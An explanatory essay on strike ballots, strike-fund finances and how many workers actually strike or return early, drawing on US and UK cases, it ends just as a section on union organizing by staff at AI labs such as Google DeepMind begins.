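Teachers in Arizona held a strike vote in 2018, although they had no right to bargain collectively and the state considered teacher strikes illegal. Arizona Educators United, a group started on Facebook that March, had recruited volunteers in schools across the state. It worked with the Arizona Education Association, a union with about 20,000 members, but opened the vote to other school employees too.

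The organizers began with something easier. On April 11, teachers met outside their schools before classes and walked in together, often with parents. By the organizers' count, more than 100,000 people took part. The next day, the governor offered a 20 percent raise by 2020. The organizers did not trust the offer and wanted more money for schools generally, so they went ahead with the vote.

From April 17 to 19, volunteers handed out and collected paper ballots at their own schools, and the two organizations added up the results. About 57,000 people voted, and 78 percent of them, or some 44,000, supported a walkout. No law set a threshold. No agency checked the eligible voters against a payroll list or watched the count, so outsiders had to rely on the organizers' figures.

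The walkout began a week later, on April 26, and lasted six school days. More than 1,000 schools closed. District officials shut schools when they expected too few staff to run them, which greatly protected the people who took part, because a teacher whose school had closed had not individually failed to show up. In effect, each school had its own threshold for closing, and staff could find out whether they had reached it by talking to each other and to the principal.

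The teachers went back to work after the legislature passed a budget with money for the governor's raises. They did not get most of the other funding they had asked for, and a court later removed their proposed tax increase from the November ballot. But a vote with no legal standing had led to one of the largest teacher walkouts in the country's history. The vote probably worked because the people voting had already seen their colleagues outside the school on April 11, knew the volunteer who handed them the ballot, and were only days away from the walkout.

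### The strike vote as a conditional pledge

In most US unions, the threshold in a strike vote controls what the leaders may do. Meeting it does not assure a worker that enough colleagues will stop work. A requirement like Chicago's gives far more assurance. If 75 people in a workplace of 100 vote yes, a worker who needs 60 people to strike would still have them if one in five yes voters did not strike.

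Someone who votes yes in a losing strike ballot gives up no pay, and if the ballot was secret, the employer can't single them out. The group loses more, because an employer that hears the vote failed knows it can press its advantage, whereas a card drive that stalls at 20 percent can end quietly. Practice votes reduce this danger because a union can keep a poor result private and try again.

A yes vote does not oblige a worker to strike, though US unions can fine members who work during a strike unless they resign from the union first. Strike pay gives workers another reason to stay out. Otherwise the union depends on workers expecting each other to strike. A secret ballot doesn't reinforce that expectation, because workers don't know how their colleagues voted and can't hold them to it.

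In the United States, the union usually counts the votes itself, as Arizona's organizers did. British unions must appoint an independent scrutineer for all but the smallest ballots. An employer that doubts a union's figures can wait until the deadline to see whether workers strike, but a hesitant worker has to decide before then. A count of yes votes in their own department, checked by someone they trust, would tell that worker more than a national yes vote of 97 percent.

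## How strike funds work

A worker who trusts the count of yes votes still has to consider how long their household can manage without wages. A strike fund replaces part of those wages with money that members have paid in over many years. In September 2026, the United Auto Workers was paying $550 a week to 1,200 strikers at Bradford White, a water heater manufacturer in Michigan, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Bradford White strike entering decisive stage* (2026). The site is hostile to the union's leaders and considers the sum far too low.

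### Where the money comes from

UAW members who can legally strike pay two and a half hours' wages a month in dues. According to UAW's *Solidarity Magazine* (2025), the strike fund gets all the dues from the last half hour. It also gets 30 percent of the dues from the first two hours, but it normally keeps 5 percent and returns the rest to the union's local branches and general fund.

A member earning $30 an hour therefore pays $75 a month, of which $18 stays in the strike fund. If the fund falls below $500 million, the rebates stop until it passes $550 million. While they are stopped, $33 of the member's monthly dues stays in the fund. Public-sector members also pay the extra half hour's wages, although most of them have no right to strike.

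A member who pays in $18 a month takes about two and a half years to cover one week of strike pay. The fund can afford this because few members are on strike at any time, so it works much like insurance. In 2024 it took in $86.5 million and spent $40.6 million, and more than half of that spending went to organizing new members.

UAW's *Your Dues at Work* (2025) describes a plan to cut dues to two hours' pay once the strike fund reached $850 million. In June 2026, with the fund close to that level, convention delegates raised the threshold to $1.3 billion by a majority of about two thirds, according to Labor Notes' *Auto Worker Delegates Back Union's Fighting Direction at UAW Convention*. Some opponents had hoped to bring home a dues cut and complained that the union was changing the target. The delegates also raised the limit on what the union can take from the fund for organizing and contract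 campaigns before the next convention, from $60 million to $100 million.

### Who gets strike pay

To get strike pay, a UAW member must be up to date with dues the day before the strike and on the active payroll when it starts. People who are already laid off don't qualify, but new employees can if they join in time. Members must also do the strike work their local assigns, usually picketing. UAW Local 276's *Strike Duty Instructions* (2023) also list kitchen duty and driving.

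Strikers receive a fifth of the weekly benefit for each weekday of pay they miss, starting on the first day. The fund also covers medical care and prescriptions, but not dental or vision care. The UAW guide to strike assistance still lists the earlier weekly benefit of $500. It says that strikers who earn at least that much from another job lose the weekly payment but keep their health coverage. A striker who crosses a picket line immediately loses all benefits.

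The union paid less when it struck General Motors in 2019. Strikers got $250 a week, and nothing for the first seven days. In 2022, delegates won pay from the first day of a strike. When members of the machinists' union struck Boeing in 2024, their union paid them $250 a week, starting in the third week. The totals below use the weekly rate at the start of each strike.

| | Weekly strike pay | Starts | Total after two weeks | Total after six weeks |
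|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAW, 2019 | $250 | Day 8 | $250 | $1,250 |
| Machinists at Boeing, 2024 | $250 | Week 3 | $0 | $1,000 |
| UAW, 2026 | $550 | Day 1 | $1,100 | $3,300 |

A waiting period saves the union money, especially in short strikes, but it leaves strikers with no income when the union most needs a good turnout. The World Socialist Web Site (2019) argued that the wait also gave union leaders a financial reason to settle within a week. That is plausible, though the General Motors strike lasted 40 days.

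### How long the money lasts

Ignoring other income and costs, the number of weeks a strike fund lasts is its balance divided by the total benefits it pays each week. Before the UAW's contracts with General Motors, Ford and Stellantis expired in September 2023, the union's president, Shawn Fain, told its locals that the fund held about $825 million (Fain 2023, *Questions about Strike Pay*). Paying $500 a week to all 146,000 members at the three companies would have cost $73 million a week, so the money would have run out after about 11 weeks.

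Health coverage would have used up the fund sooner. If it cost the fund $150 per striker per week, for instance, the money would have lasted less than nine weeks. Dues from members still at work and investment returns help replenish the fund. The union spent $81 million on strike benefits in 2019, but the fund shrank by only $28 million, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2023). However, a strike at all three companies would have cut off much of the dues income, since their workers made up about two fifths of the membership.

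The union instead struck one plant at each company and added more as talks continued. By the time it reached a deal with Ford, about 16,600 of its 57,000 members there were on strike, according to Fortune (2023). Their strike pay cost $8.3 million a week, compared with $28.5 million if all 57,000 had walked out. The other members kept earning wages, and the union could call them out later.

Under this approach, some workers who are not on strike can also lose pay, because a company can lay them off when a strike elsewhere leaves them without parts or work. The 2023 settlements included roughly $100 a day for both strikers and people laid off because of the strike, according to Wayne State University's *UAW deals would pay workers who were on strike, laid-off*. Strikers received this on top of strike pay, but nobody could have counted on it when the strike began.

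The fund stood at $728 million at the end of 2023 and $774 million a year later. By June 2026 it was approaching $850 million. That would cover just over 10 weeks of strike pay, at $550 a week, for the 150,000 workers whose contracts with the three companies expire in 2028. Some delegates wanted to raise strike pay to $625, which would have cut that to about nine weeks. A fund of $1.3 billion would last almost 16 weeks at $550.

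### What strike pay changes for a worker

A worker with $6,000 in savings who needs $1,000 a week to live on can stay on strike for six weeks without strike pay. Strike pay of $250 a week from the third week extends that to a little over seven weeks, and $550 a week from the first day extends it to about 13. A strike is also less likely to collapse when workers know that their colleagues can hold out longer too.

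Strike pay also makes a strike worth joining at lower odds of success. The worker in the earlier example gained $3,000 (*b*) from a successful walkout, lost $12,000 (*c*) from a failed one, and needed an 80 percent chance of success. Six weeks of strike pay at $550 a week adds $3,300 to either outcome, which lowers the necessary chance to 8,700/15,000, or 58 percent. In general, a payment *s* that arrives whether the strike wins or loses lowers the necessary chance from *c*/(*b* + *c*) to (*c* − *s*)/(*b* + *c*).

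That is a large improvement, but working still pays better than striking. In 2023 the highest-paid assembly workers earned up to $1,280 for a 40-hour week, according to The Conversation's *What are strike funds* (2023), so the $500 benefit replaced about 39 percent of their wages. Someone who stayed at work would have earned $780 more a week and probably got the same raise afterwards. Strike pay also doesn't protect workers from permanent replacement, where the employer hires someone who keeps the striker's job after the strike ends.

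When strikers must picket to receive strike pay, a member who voted yes in secret and then stays at home gets nothing. Those who turn up see one another every few days, and the union can tell from attendance records which departments are starting to drop out while there is still time to call people. This is only possible because strikers have already given up their secrecy. A fund that paid people without knowing who they were could not check whether they had stopped work.

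### What an employer learns from the balance

US unions file annual financial reports with the Labor Department that anyone can read, so an employer can estimate how long a union could pay strikers. A large balance makes a threat to strike more believable, which is presumably why Fain wrote that the union was "financially ready for a fight." If the balance is small, the employer knows roughly how long it would have to wait. The estimate is much less useful when the union strikes only selected plants, because the employer doesn't know how many people the union will call out.

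The published figure may also differ from what a union can spend at short notice. At the end of 2024, the UAW counted $638 million of its strike fund as liquid. Most of the rest was in other investments, and the accounts listed investments at their purchase price rather than their market price.

Hall and Eckert of Reuters reported that the union's board had voted to sell about $340 million of shares in August 2023 to have cash ready for the strike. The union then left most of the money out of the stock market for more than a year, and its staff estimated that this had cost it $80 million in gains. CBT News' *UAW monitor cites governance failures in delayed strike fund investments* reports that a court-appointed monitor later called that estimate exaggerated and found no misconduct, but found that leaders had been unclear about who was responsible for reinvesting the money.

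An employer also must judge whether the union will spend its strike fund. The UAW paid only $8.5 million in strike benefits in 2025, about 1 percent of the fund. The World Socialist Web Site's *United Auto Workers financial report shows 2025 another bumper year* (2026) treats this as evidence that leaders avoid strikes to protect their investments. Low spending could also mean employers settle because they believe the threat. Daimler Truck settled two hours before its contract expired in April 2024, and the union's chair at one of its plants told Labor Notes that managers knew the threat was real. He cited the strike six months earlier. This suggests that a record of using the fund may matter as much as its size.

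### Paying people when too few sign

Strike pay goes to people who act, whereas the dominant assurance contract that Tabarrok proposed pays people who sign up if too few others do. An entrepreneur offers the contract to *N* people. If fewer than *K* accept, the entrepreneur pays *F* to each person who accepted. If at least *K* accept, each of them pays a price *S*, and the entrepreneur provides a shared good worth *V* to each of the *N* people, including those who declined. *V* must be larger than *S*.

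Suppose the contract succeeds only if everyone accepts, so *K* equals *N*. Someone who accepts gets *F* if the contract fails and *V* − *S* if it succeeds. Someone who declines makes the contract fail and gets nothing. Accepting is therefore better whatever the others do, which economists call a dominant strategy. If everyone reasons this way, the entrepreneur never pays *F*.

With an ordinary refund, *F* is zero, so a drive that needs 60 signatures can stall at 40. With a failure payment, the 41st through 60th people each gain by signing, and the 60th signature brings about the good. But people still have a reason to free ride when the contract needs only 60 of 100 people, since anyone who expects 60 others to sign does better by declining.

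The guarantee also weakens when the entrepreneur doesn't know how much people value the good. In one of Tabarrok's examples, people's valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the good costs nothing to produce. Even then, with a large group, the entrepreneur's most profitable contract succeeds only half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts can't raise much money in most realistic situations, because it is hard to find many people who are sure to value the good above some minimum.

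Laboratory results are more encouraging. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) reports that refund bonuses increased the provision of shared goods in an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok writes that the bonuses also worked in his own later experiments. But he is promoting his own invention, and the participants were not risking their jobs.

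It would be easy to add a payment to a conditional pledge to walk out, so that signers receive money if the drive fails. If being exposed to their employer by a failed drive is as bad for each signer as losing $300, a $400 payment leaves them $100 ahead. Signing is then worthwhile however unlikely success seems. If the drive stops at 59 signatures, the payments total $23,600, which someone has to fund.

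The bigger problem is that Tabarrok's contract requires people who accept it to pay if it succeeds, while a pledge can't force anyone to walk out. A worker who didn't intend to strike could sign, collect $400 if the drive failed, and keep working if it succeeded. The payment could help the drive reach 60 signatures by attracting the people least likely to keep their word. Strike pay avoids this problem because nobody receives it for signing.

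| Arrangement | When it pays | Fear it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund | Returns contributions if too few people join | Contributing in vain |
| Dominant assurance contract | Pays a bonus if too few people join | Signing up for a drive that fails |
| Strike fund | Pays during the strike, whether or not it wins | Running out of money |

### Does strike pay make strikes longer?

Strike pay could lengthen strikes by letting workers hold out, or shorten them by convincing the employer that waiting is pointless. It is hard to separate these effects by comparing strikes, because unions also pay more when strikes go on longer. Nearly four weeks into the 2019 General Motors strike, the UAW raised weekly pay from $250 to $275 and let strikers keep it while working part-time elsewhere, according to Michigan Public's *UAW boosts strike pay for GM workers as talks continue* (2019). Longer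 strikes would therefore tend to have higher strike pay even if the pay had no effect on their length.

The best-known cases don't show a clear link between strike pay and strike length either. The General Motors strike lasted 40 days on the older, lower benefit, and the 2023 strikes lasted about six weeks on $500 a week. Boeing's machinists stayed out for 53 days in 2024, with no strike pay for the first two weeks. These strikes differed in too many other ways to settle the matter, but they show that workers sometimes hold out for a long time on very little.

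Unemployment benefits offer a better comparison because states, rather than the union in a particular dispute, set the rules. Most US states deny strikers these benefits, but New York and New Jersey pay them after a waiting period. In a 1989 study, the economists Robert Hutchens, David Lipsky and Robert Stern found that strikes were more frequent where strikers could get more generous benefits. This suggests that income support makes workers more willing to strike, but it is not evidence that they stay out longer.

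There is even less evidence on whether strike pay keeps people from going back to work early. Strikers with more money can probably stay out longer, and losing their benefits if they cross the picket line gives them another reason to do so. But money is not the only thing that keeps people at work. In a strike at Tesla's Swedish workshops that began in October 2023, the metalworkers' union IF Metall paid strikers 130 percent of their wages, and some mechanics still went to work.

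### Money from the public, and insurance for employers

Workers without a strike fund can ask the public for help. When West Virginia's teachers walked out in 2018, an online appeal raised more than $300,000, enough to give each of about 20,000 teachers $15. During the 2023 Hollywood actors' strike, a charitable foundation linked to the actors' union raised more than $15 million in three weeks, much of it from film stars. That was less than $100 for each of the union's 160,000 members.

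Such hardship funds therefore usually give grants to people who can show need. A few thousand dollars can stop an eviction, and may keep the most vulnerable strikers from having to return to work. But a worker deciding whether to strike can't plan around a grant as they can around a strike fund's published benefit, because they don't know how much strangers will donate or whether their own application will succeed.

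Employers have also pooled money against strikes. In 1958, six US airlines signed a mutual aid pact. If a strike grounded one of them, the others would pay it the extra revenue they earned from passengers who switched to them, minus their added costs. Later versions guaranteed a minimum payment, and by the 1970s a grounded airline could receive up to half its normal operating expenses in the first weeks of a strike.

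Like a strike fund for workers, the pact let airlines go longer without their usual income. It also removed much of the pressure that an employer normally faces from losing customers to a rival. In 1975, the researchers Herbert Unterberger and Edward Koziara argued that airline strikes had become longer as the payments grew. As with strike pay, this pattern doesn't prove that the payments lengthened strikes, because airlines had more reason to increase them when they expected long strikes.

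Congress canceled the pact in 1978. It allowed new pacts only if they paid nothing for the first 30 days of a strike, paid for no more than eight weeks, and required the airline to accept binding arbitration if the strikers asked for it. The airlines did not revive the arrangement on those terms. Employers' associations in Sweden and Germany still keep their own strike funds, which compensate member companies during labor disputes.

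## How many workers join a strike and how many go back early

Suppose 80 of 100 workers vote to strike. On the first day 60 workers stay away from work, 56 of whom voted yes, and 15 of the 60 go back before the strike ends. The first-day follow-through rate is the share of yes voters who stop work when the strike begins, here 56 out of 80, or 70 percent. The early return rate is the share of strikers who go back before the strike ends, here 15 out of 60, or 25 percent.

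Reports of strikes often combine workers who never walked out with those who walked out and went back early. If 40 of an employer's 100 workers never walk out and another 15 go back early, the employer can truthfully say that 55 worked during the strike. All 55 are crossovers, but the two groups pose different problems for someone who will strike only alongside 60 colleagues. If many yes voters never walk out, the vote overstated support for a strike. If many strikers go back, the support was real but faded, often as their savings ran out.

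### Why unions and employers report different numbers

When a strike ballot is secret, nobody can directly measure what share of yes voters strike on the first day. The employer knows who was absent and the union knows who picketed, but neither knows how those people voted. The usual substitute is the number of strikers divided by the number of yes votes. That ratio can mislead because some strikers voted no or didn't vote.

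Strikers are also hard to count, because an absent worker may be sick, on vacation or between shifts. A union can count all of these people as strikers, while an employer may count only those whose pay it has stopped. The employer can then divide that number by everyone on the payroll, including people who had no shift that day, which makes the strike look even smaller.

Counting early returns is also difficult because someone has to track the same people over time. An employer's announced count of staff at work may include managers, new hires and people who never struck. Both sides also have a reason to skew the figures during the strike, because strikers who think others are going back are more likely to go back themselves.

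### England's resident doctors

The best public record comes from England's resident doctors. These are qualified doctors still in training, and they make up about half the doctors in the National Health Service (NHS). They held 15 rounds of strikes between March 2023 and April 2026, mostly over pay. Hospitals reported each day how many were absent because of the strike, so these official counts can be compared with the ballots held by the doctors' union, the British Medical Association (BMA).

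In the ballot that ended in July 2025, 53,766 resident doctors could vote, 55 percent did, and 90 percent of those voted to strike. Full Fact's *Did most resident doctors vote to strike?* calculates that the 26,766 yes votes were 49.8 percent of those eligible. The union could therefore claim a resounding majority, while the health secretary could say that most members had not voted for a strike. England had about 77,000 resident doctors, so roughly 35 percent of them voted yes.

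An average of 16,162 doctors were absent each day in the July strike and 17,236 in November, according to NHS England's *NHS maintained almost all care for patients during doctors’ strike* (2025). The Independent's *NHS went ahead with 95 per cent of hospital appointments* gives 19,120 for December. A government statement to the UK Parliament put the average in April 2023 at around 26,000. In the ballot for that strike, about 36,000 doctors had voted yes, or 98 percent of those who voted.

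| Strike | Yes votes in the ballot | Average absent each day | Absent per 100 yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | About 36,000 | About 26,000 | 72 |
| July 2025 | 26,766 | 16,162 | 60 |
| November 2025 | 26,766 | 17,236 | 64 |
| December 2025 | 26,766 | 19,120 | 71 |

The last column doesn't measure follow-through, because hospitals run all week and a doctor with no shift on a strike day can't strike. Each of the 2025 strikes included a weekend, while the April 2023 strike ran from Tuesday to Friday, which explains part of the apparent fall between them. NHS England attributed part of the rise in November to hospitals having more doctors on duty in winter.

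Doctors on leave are missing from the counts too. The BMA pointed out that many use up their remaining vacation in July, before they change posts in August. *UK Health Workers’ Experiences of Striking and Not Striking* (Essex and Smithard, 2026) describes a doctor who wanted to support the strikes without withholding care, and arranged to be on vacation, or on research days outside the NHS, whenever there was a strike. Such a doctor reduces the hospital's cover much as a striker does, but isn't included in any official count.

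These gaps make follow-through look too low, but counting strikers who never voted yes makes it look too high. There may be many such strikers, because about 50,000 resident doctors could legally join the 2025 strikes without having voted for them.

As a rough estimate, if 70 percent of doctors are due at work on an average strike day, about 18,700 of the yes voters could have struck on a given day in July 2025. The share of those yes voters who struck would be 86 percent if all 16,162 absent doctors had voted yes, and 65 percent if a quarter of the absent doctors had not. Neither assumption comes from data, but both are reasonable, and the true rate probably lies between the two results.

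#### Disputed counts and repeated strikes

NHS England's *NHS protected thousands more appointments during doctors strike* (2025) said that less than a third of resident doctors joined the July strike, 1,243 fewer (7.5 percent) than in the previous round a year earlier. The BMA called the true number "almost impossible to know," according to Bennett, in *BMA hits back*. The union had a point, because NHS England's own figure for July later rose. A drop of 1,243, or 7.5 percent, implies about 15,300 strikers a day, but by November NHS England was giving the July average as 16,162. Late reports from hospitals may explain the change, since NHS England's *Preparedness for potential industrial action in the NHS* describes the counts as provisional and says that some hospital trusts could not supply them.

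Healthcare Management's *Resident doctor strike turnout is down, NHS chief says* reports that partway through the November strike, the head of NHS England told staff of "really encouraging early indications" that fewer doctors were striking than in any earlier round. The final average was higher than July's. A doctor still deciding on the fourth day whether to join would have heard from the employer that the strike was fading when it was not.

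Participation fell over the dispute's first year and a half. Absences peaked at up to 29,243 in March 2023 (Parr, *Nearly 200,000 appointments and procedures cancelled during last week’s junior doctors’ strike*, 2023) and at 23,001 in the strike of June and July 2024 (NHS England, *NHS publishes data following junior doctors strike*, 2024). Phillips (2025), in *Completely Unreasonable*, a paper from a think tank that opposed the strikes, calls this "strike attrition" and calculates that about 24 percent of resident doctors struck on an average strike day over that period.

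The decline was not steady. The peak fell to 20,342 in July 2023 but was back at 25,446 by January 2024, and the daily average rose through the second half of 2025. The weekend before the December 2025 strike, the BMA asked members about a new government offer. Turnout was 65 percent, and 83 percent of those who voted rejected the offer, according to Newswav's *Streeting says he wants to avoid strikes next year*. The strike that followed was the largest of the three that year. Asking people about the current offer just before they act may make them more likely to follow through, though three strikes in different seasons can't establish that.

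National averages also hide large differences between workplaces. HSJ's *Revealed* reports wide variation in the share of resident doctors who struck that December. Some of the health workers Essex and Smithard interviewed hardly noticed the strikes because so few people in their departments had joined. Other non-strikers sympathized but could not afford to lose the pay.

The doctors accepted a deal in June 2026. Their longest strike had lasted six days, after which everyone went back to work together, so their record is much better evidence of how many workers follow through on the first day than of how many go back early. Longer strikes are more useful for studying early returns.

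### The miners' strike and its missing ballot

The British miners' strike began in March 1984 over plans to close coal mines. Leaders of the National Union of Mineworkers approved strikes area by area and never held a national ballot. Pickets traveled to mines that were still working. In Nottinghamshire, where jobs were more secure than in most areas, 73 percent of voters in a local ballot opposed a strike, and most miners there worked throughout.

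| Area | Workforce | On strike, November 19, 1984 | On strike, March 1, 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Wales | 21,500 | 99.6% | 93% |
| Yorkshire | 56,000 | 97% | 83% |
| Scotland | 13,100 | 94% | 69% |
| North East England | 23,000 | 96% | 60% |
| Nottinghamshire | 30,000 | 20% | 22% |
| All areas | 196,000 | 74% | 60% |

In total, about 144,000 workers were still on strike in November and about 118,000 were still out 15 weeks later, so nearly a fifth had gone back in that time. The figures are rough, and the small rise in Nottinghamshire is probably an error.

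By November the strikers had gone eight months without strike pay, and the government had cut their families' welfare benefits on the assumption that they were receiving some. The National Coal Board, which ran the mines, offered bonuses to men who returned in time for Christmas, and thousands did. More returned in February, after talks failed. At the end of that month the board announced that more than half of all miners were at work. That total included the tens of thousands who had never stopped, and according to the area figures, 60 percent were still on strike. On March 3, union delegates voted 98 to 91 to go back without an agreement.

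The missing ballot badly hurt the strike at the start, because it gave Nottinghamshire's miners a principled reason to keep working and helped opponents persuade judges that the strike was unlawful in some areas. It explains much less about who went back later. Miners at most pits in South Wales initially voted against striking and came out only when pickets arrived, but fewer of them then went back than in any other large coalfield. Many lived in villages built around a single mine, where neighbors shared food and everyone knew who had gone back. A vote can help bring people out, but relations among colleagues afterwards seem to matter more for keeping them out.

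### Controllers who met their threshold and lost

The US air traffic controllers' union, PATCO, used something close to a conditional pledge. Its leaders decided to strike only if 80 percent of all federal controllers, including nonmembers, voted for it. In June 1981 the vote fell short, and the union's president accepted the government's offer. Members rejected it by 95 percent, and a second strike vote passed the threshold.

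On August 3, 1981, about 13,000 air traffic controllers went on strike, roughly three quarters of the workforce. If 80 percent had voted yes, around nine in ten of those voters went on strike, even though the strike was illegal. President Reagan gave the strikers 48 hours to return. About 1,300 did, and he fired more than 11,000 who did not.

An early return rate of 10 percent is high for two days, but low for people who had just heard the president threaten to end their careers. Many believed that the government could not run the airports without them, but supervisors, military controllers and those who had stayed at work soon had most flights running again. The return rate stopped rising after the deadline because most of the strikers no longer had jobs to return to.

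The controllers could accurately judge from their threshold how many colleagues would join the strike, but not how long the government could manage without them. An employer that has prepared for 80 percent of its staff to leave may need fewer people than the strikers think.

### Football players and weekly paychecks

National Football League players struck on September 22, 1987, mainly for the right to change teams more freely. The league canceled one weekend of games and then filled the teams with replacements. Fewer than 100 of roughly 1,600 players had crossed the picket line by the first weekend of replacement games, and more than 200 had by the third weekend. About 15 percent had crossed when the union called off the strike on October 15, after 24 days, without a new contract.

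These players earned far more than miners but went back much faster. The union had no strike fund, and each missed game cost a player one sixteenth of his annual salary, about $15,000 on average. Most had careers of only a few years, so they could not expect to earn the money back. The owners also required players to report by Wednesday to play and be paid that weekend, so each striker had to decide again every week whether to return, after seeing who had already gone back.

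Some stars crossed, including Joe Montana, the San Francisco quarterback, who returned with several teammates. Everyone in the league knew within hours. Nobody crossed in Washington, where the players had agreed to stay together and practiced as a group during the strike. All the teams faced the same league, deadlines and loss of pay, so the difference probably had a lot to do with how teammates treated the decision to cross. Letting colleagues see who has crossed can therefore help keep a united group together, but it can also weaken a divided one by showing that others have already left.

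### Two strikes at Caterpillar

The United Auto Workers struck the machinery maker Caterpillar twice in the 1990s, with largely the same workforce. The first strike began in November 1991 and eventually involved about 12,600 people. After five months, Caterpillar told the strikers to return or lose their jobs to permanent replacements. At most about 1,000 had gone back to work when the union called off the strike on April 14, 1992, less than two weeks after the threat.

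The second strike began in June 1994, over what the union said was illegal conduct by Caterpillar. Striking on that ground protected the workers from permanent replacement, and the union raised strike pay well above its usual $100 a week. The company kept its factories running with managers, office staff, temporary workers and strikers who came back. By the time the union ended the strike in December 1995, about 4,000 of some 13,000 strikers had returned to work. Those still out voted heavily against the company's latest offer, but their leaders sent them back.

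| Strike | Strikers at the start of the count | Returned early | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miners | 144,000 | 18% | Last 15 weeks of a year-long strike |
| Controllers | 13,000 | 10% | 2 days, before the mass dismissal |
| Football players | 1,600 | 15% | 24 days |
| Caterpillar, 1991–92 | 12,600 | Up to 8% | About 5 months |
| Caterpillar, 1994–95 | 13,000 | About 30% | 17 months |

The lower figure for Caterpillar's first strike doesn't show that the threat of replacement failed, because the strike ended within two weeks of the threat, before most strikers had to choose whether to go back. In the second strike, better strike pay and more secure jobs let people hold out much longer, which also left far more time for some of them to give up. An early return rate therefore means little without the length of the strike. None of these strikes failed because most strikers had gone back. A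 large majority was still out when the leaders gave up or the employer found other ways to operate.

### Fines and the right to resign

In *NLRB v. Allis-Chalmers* (1967), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a union could fine members for working during a strike. The United Auto Workers had fined members in Wisconsin between $20 and $100 for crossing picket lines. The majority thought a union needed some way to enforce a strike that its members had voted for.

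In 1965, 143 of 1,900 workers crossed the picket line during an 18-day strike at a Boeing plant in Louisiana. The machinists' union fined them $450 each. Their basic pay was between $95 and $145 a week, so the fine was more than any of them could have earned at the basic rate by working through the whole strike.

A member can avoid such a fine by leaving the union first. In a New Hampshire strike that reached the Supreme Court in 1972, workers voted almost unanimously to strike and then agreed on a $2,000 fine for anyone who helped the company. Two of them resigned and went back to work after about six weeks, and 29 others did so months later. The Court ruled that the union could not punish people for what they did after resigning. It observed that events during a strike may change the mind of someone who voted for it.

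The union of pattern makers, who build the forms for metal castings, tried to close this gap by forbidding members to resign during a strike or when one was about to start. In May 1977, 43 of its members struck in Illinois and Wisconsin. Nobody resigned for four months, but then one man did and returned to work the next day, and 10 more people followed over the next three months. The union fined 10 of the 11 roughly what they had earned since going back. In *Pattern Makers' League v. NLRB* (1985), again by five votes to four, the Court upheld the labor board's view that a union may not impose such limits on resignation. The dissenters thought that workers who had agreed to the rule had an obligation to keep to it, because their colleagues had relied on them.

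As a result, a fine now deters only people who want to remain members or don't know they can resign. Someone who resigns loses their vote in the union but keeps their job and gets whatever contract the strikers win. The union can also have to sue to collect a fine, and suing a colleague after a lost strike may damage goodwill toward the union more than its finances.

Reputation affects nonmembers as well as members, from the first morning of a strike and for as long as people work or live near one another. The miners of South Wales and the football players in Washington stayed out with little to fear from a fine. But reputation is weakest when a strike is in trouble, because the first person to go back may lose every friend at work, while the thirtieth has the company of the 29 who went back earlier. A fine is the same for both. Reputation also matters less to someone who expects to leave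 the workplace soon, or who works alone and rarely sees the people they would let down.

### Why people go back in waves

Each person who goes back makes the strike a little less likely to succeed, which gives those still out a reason to reconsider. The worker in the earlier example needed an 80 percent chance of success to make striking worthwhile. If that worker first put the chance at 84 percent and lowered it by one point with each return, they would go back after the fifth.

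Suppose 60 people are on strike. Five of them will run out of money in the second week and go back to work whatever anyone else does. The others will stay out as long as enough colleagues do, but they differ in how many they need.

| Step | Who goes back | Number | Still on strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nobody | 0 | 60 |
| 1 | People who have run out of money | 5 | 55 |
| 2 | People who need at least 56 on strike | 8 | 47 |
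| 3 | People who need at least 50 | 12 | 35 |
| 4 | People who need at least 40 | 20 | 15 |
| 5 | People who need at least 20 | 15 | 0 |

The whole strike ends after five of the 60 strikers go back to work, although the other 55 were willing to stay out when there were 60. If a hardship grant had kept one of the five on strike, 56 would have remained and nobody else would have left. A strike can therefore collapse at one workplace and last at another with almost identical staff and savings.

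An employer that understands this will concentrate on getting the first few strikers to return. It can telephone those who seem to be wavering, offer a bonus with a deadline, or publicize each return. The law can add to the pressure. When flight attendants at the airline TWA ended a strike in 1986, the company let those who had gone back early keep their jobs ahead of more senior colleagues who had stayed out to the end. The Supreme Court ruled this lawful in 1989, so a striker who expects the strike to fail may have good reason to return before others.

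The pattern makers' strike looks like such a wave, with no returns for four months and 11 in the next three, and so does the New Hampshire strike. But strikers may also go back at about the same time because they face the same pressure. The pattern makers' first return came just after the union had rejected a contract offer, and the miners' returns rose around the Christmas bonus and again after the failed talks in February. These records can't separate the influence of colleagues from that of events. The contrast between football teams is better evidence because the events were the same for all of them. However, the teams also differed in how strongly their players had supported the strike at the start.

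### How far to trust these rates

Judging from these cases, very roughly 65 to 90 percent of people who vote to strike do so on the first day. The lower figure comes from the more cautious estimate for the English doctors and the upper one from the controllers. In strikes that last weeks or months, about 10 to 30 percent of strikers go back early. At these rates, of 100 people who vote yes, between 45 and 80 might still be on strike near the end of a hard dispute.

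Participation can exceed this range when people feel strongly enough. More than 90 percent of South Korea's resident physicians resigned in 2024 over a plan to train many more doctors, according to *Health system disruption and oncologic consequences*. They resigned individually, which in principle is a bigger step than joining a strike.

The cases chosen here make early return look more common than it is. The four famous disputes are famous partly because they were long and bitter and ended badly for the strikers. Many strikes end within days, before anyone has run out of savings, and few people write about them. The court cases are also atypical, because they arose only where some workers crossed the picket line. Even so, the 143 who crossed at Boeing were less than 8 percent of the workers there.

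The first-day rate is probably distorted the other way, because union leaders tend not to call strikes that they expect few people to join. Suppose follow-through would be 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent in six workplaces, and leaders call strikes only in the last three. A study of those strikes would find an average of 80 percent, although the average for all six workplaces is 65. During the Second World War, strikes followed fewer than a third of the US ballots that authorized them, so the cases without a strike could easily outnumber those with one. The English doctors' figures are less affected within their own dispute, because officials counted every round, including the weak ones. But the doctors had a large union and knew from the first few rounds that thousands of colleagues would join them. A group that has never stopped work together doesn't have that experience, and its first-day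 rate could well fall below 65 percent.

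## What AI lab staff have tried and proposed

In early May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI lab, voted by 98 percent to ask the company to recognize their union. No leading AI lab has yet recognized a union. Staff at other labs have signed letters, and in 2026 two writers proposed that lab staff sign pledges to stop work or resign. Most of these people are new to organizing. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that 3.7 percent of US workers in computer and mathematical occupations are in unions, compared with 10 percent in other industries.

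### The recognition bid at Google DeepMind

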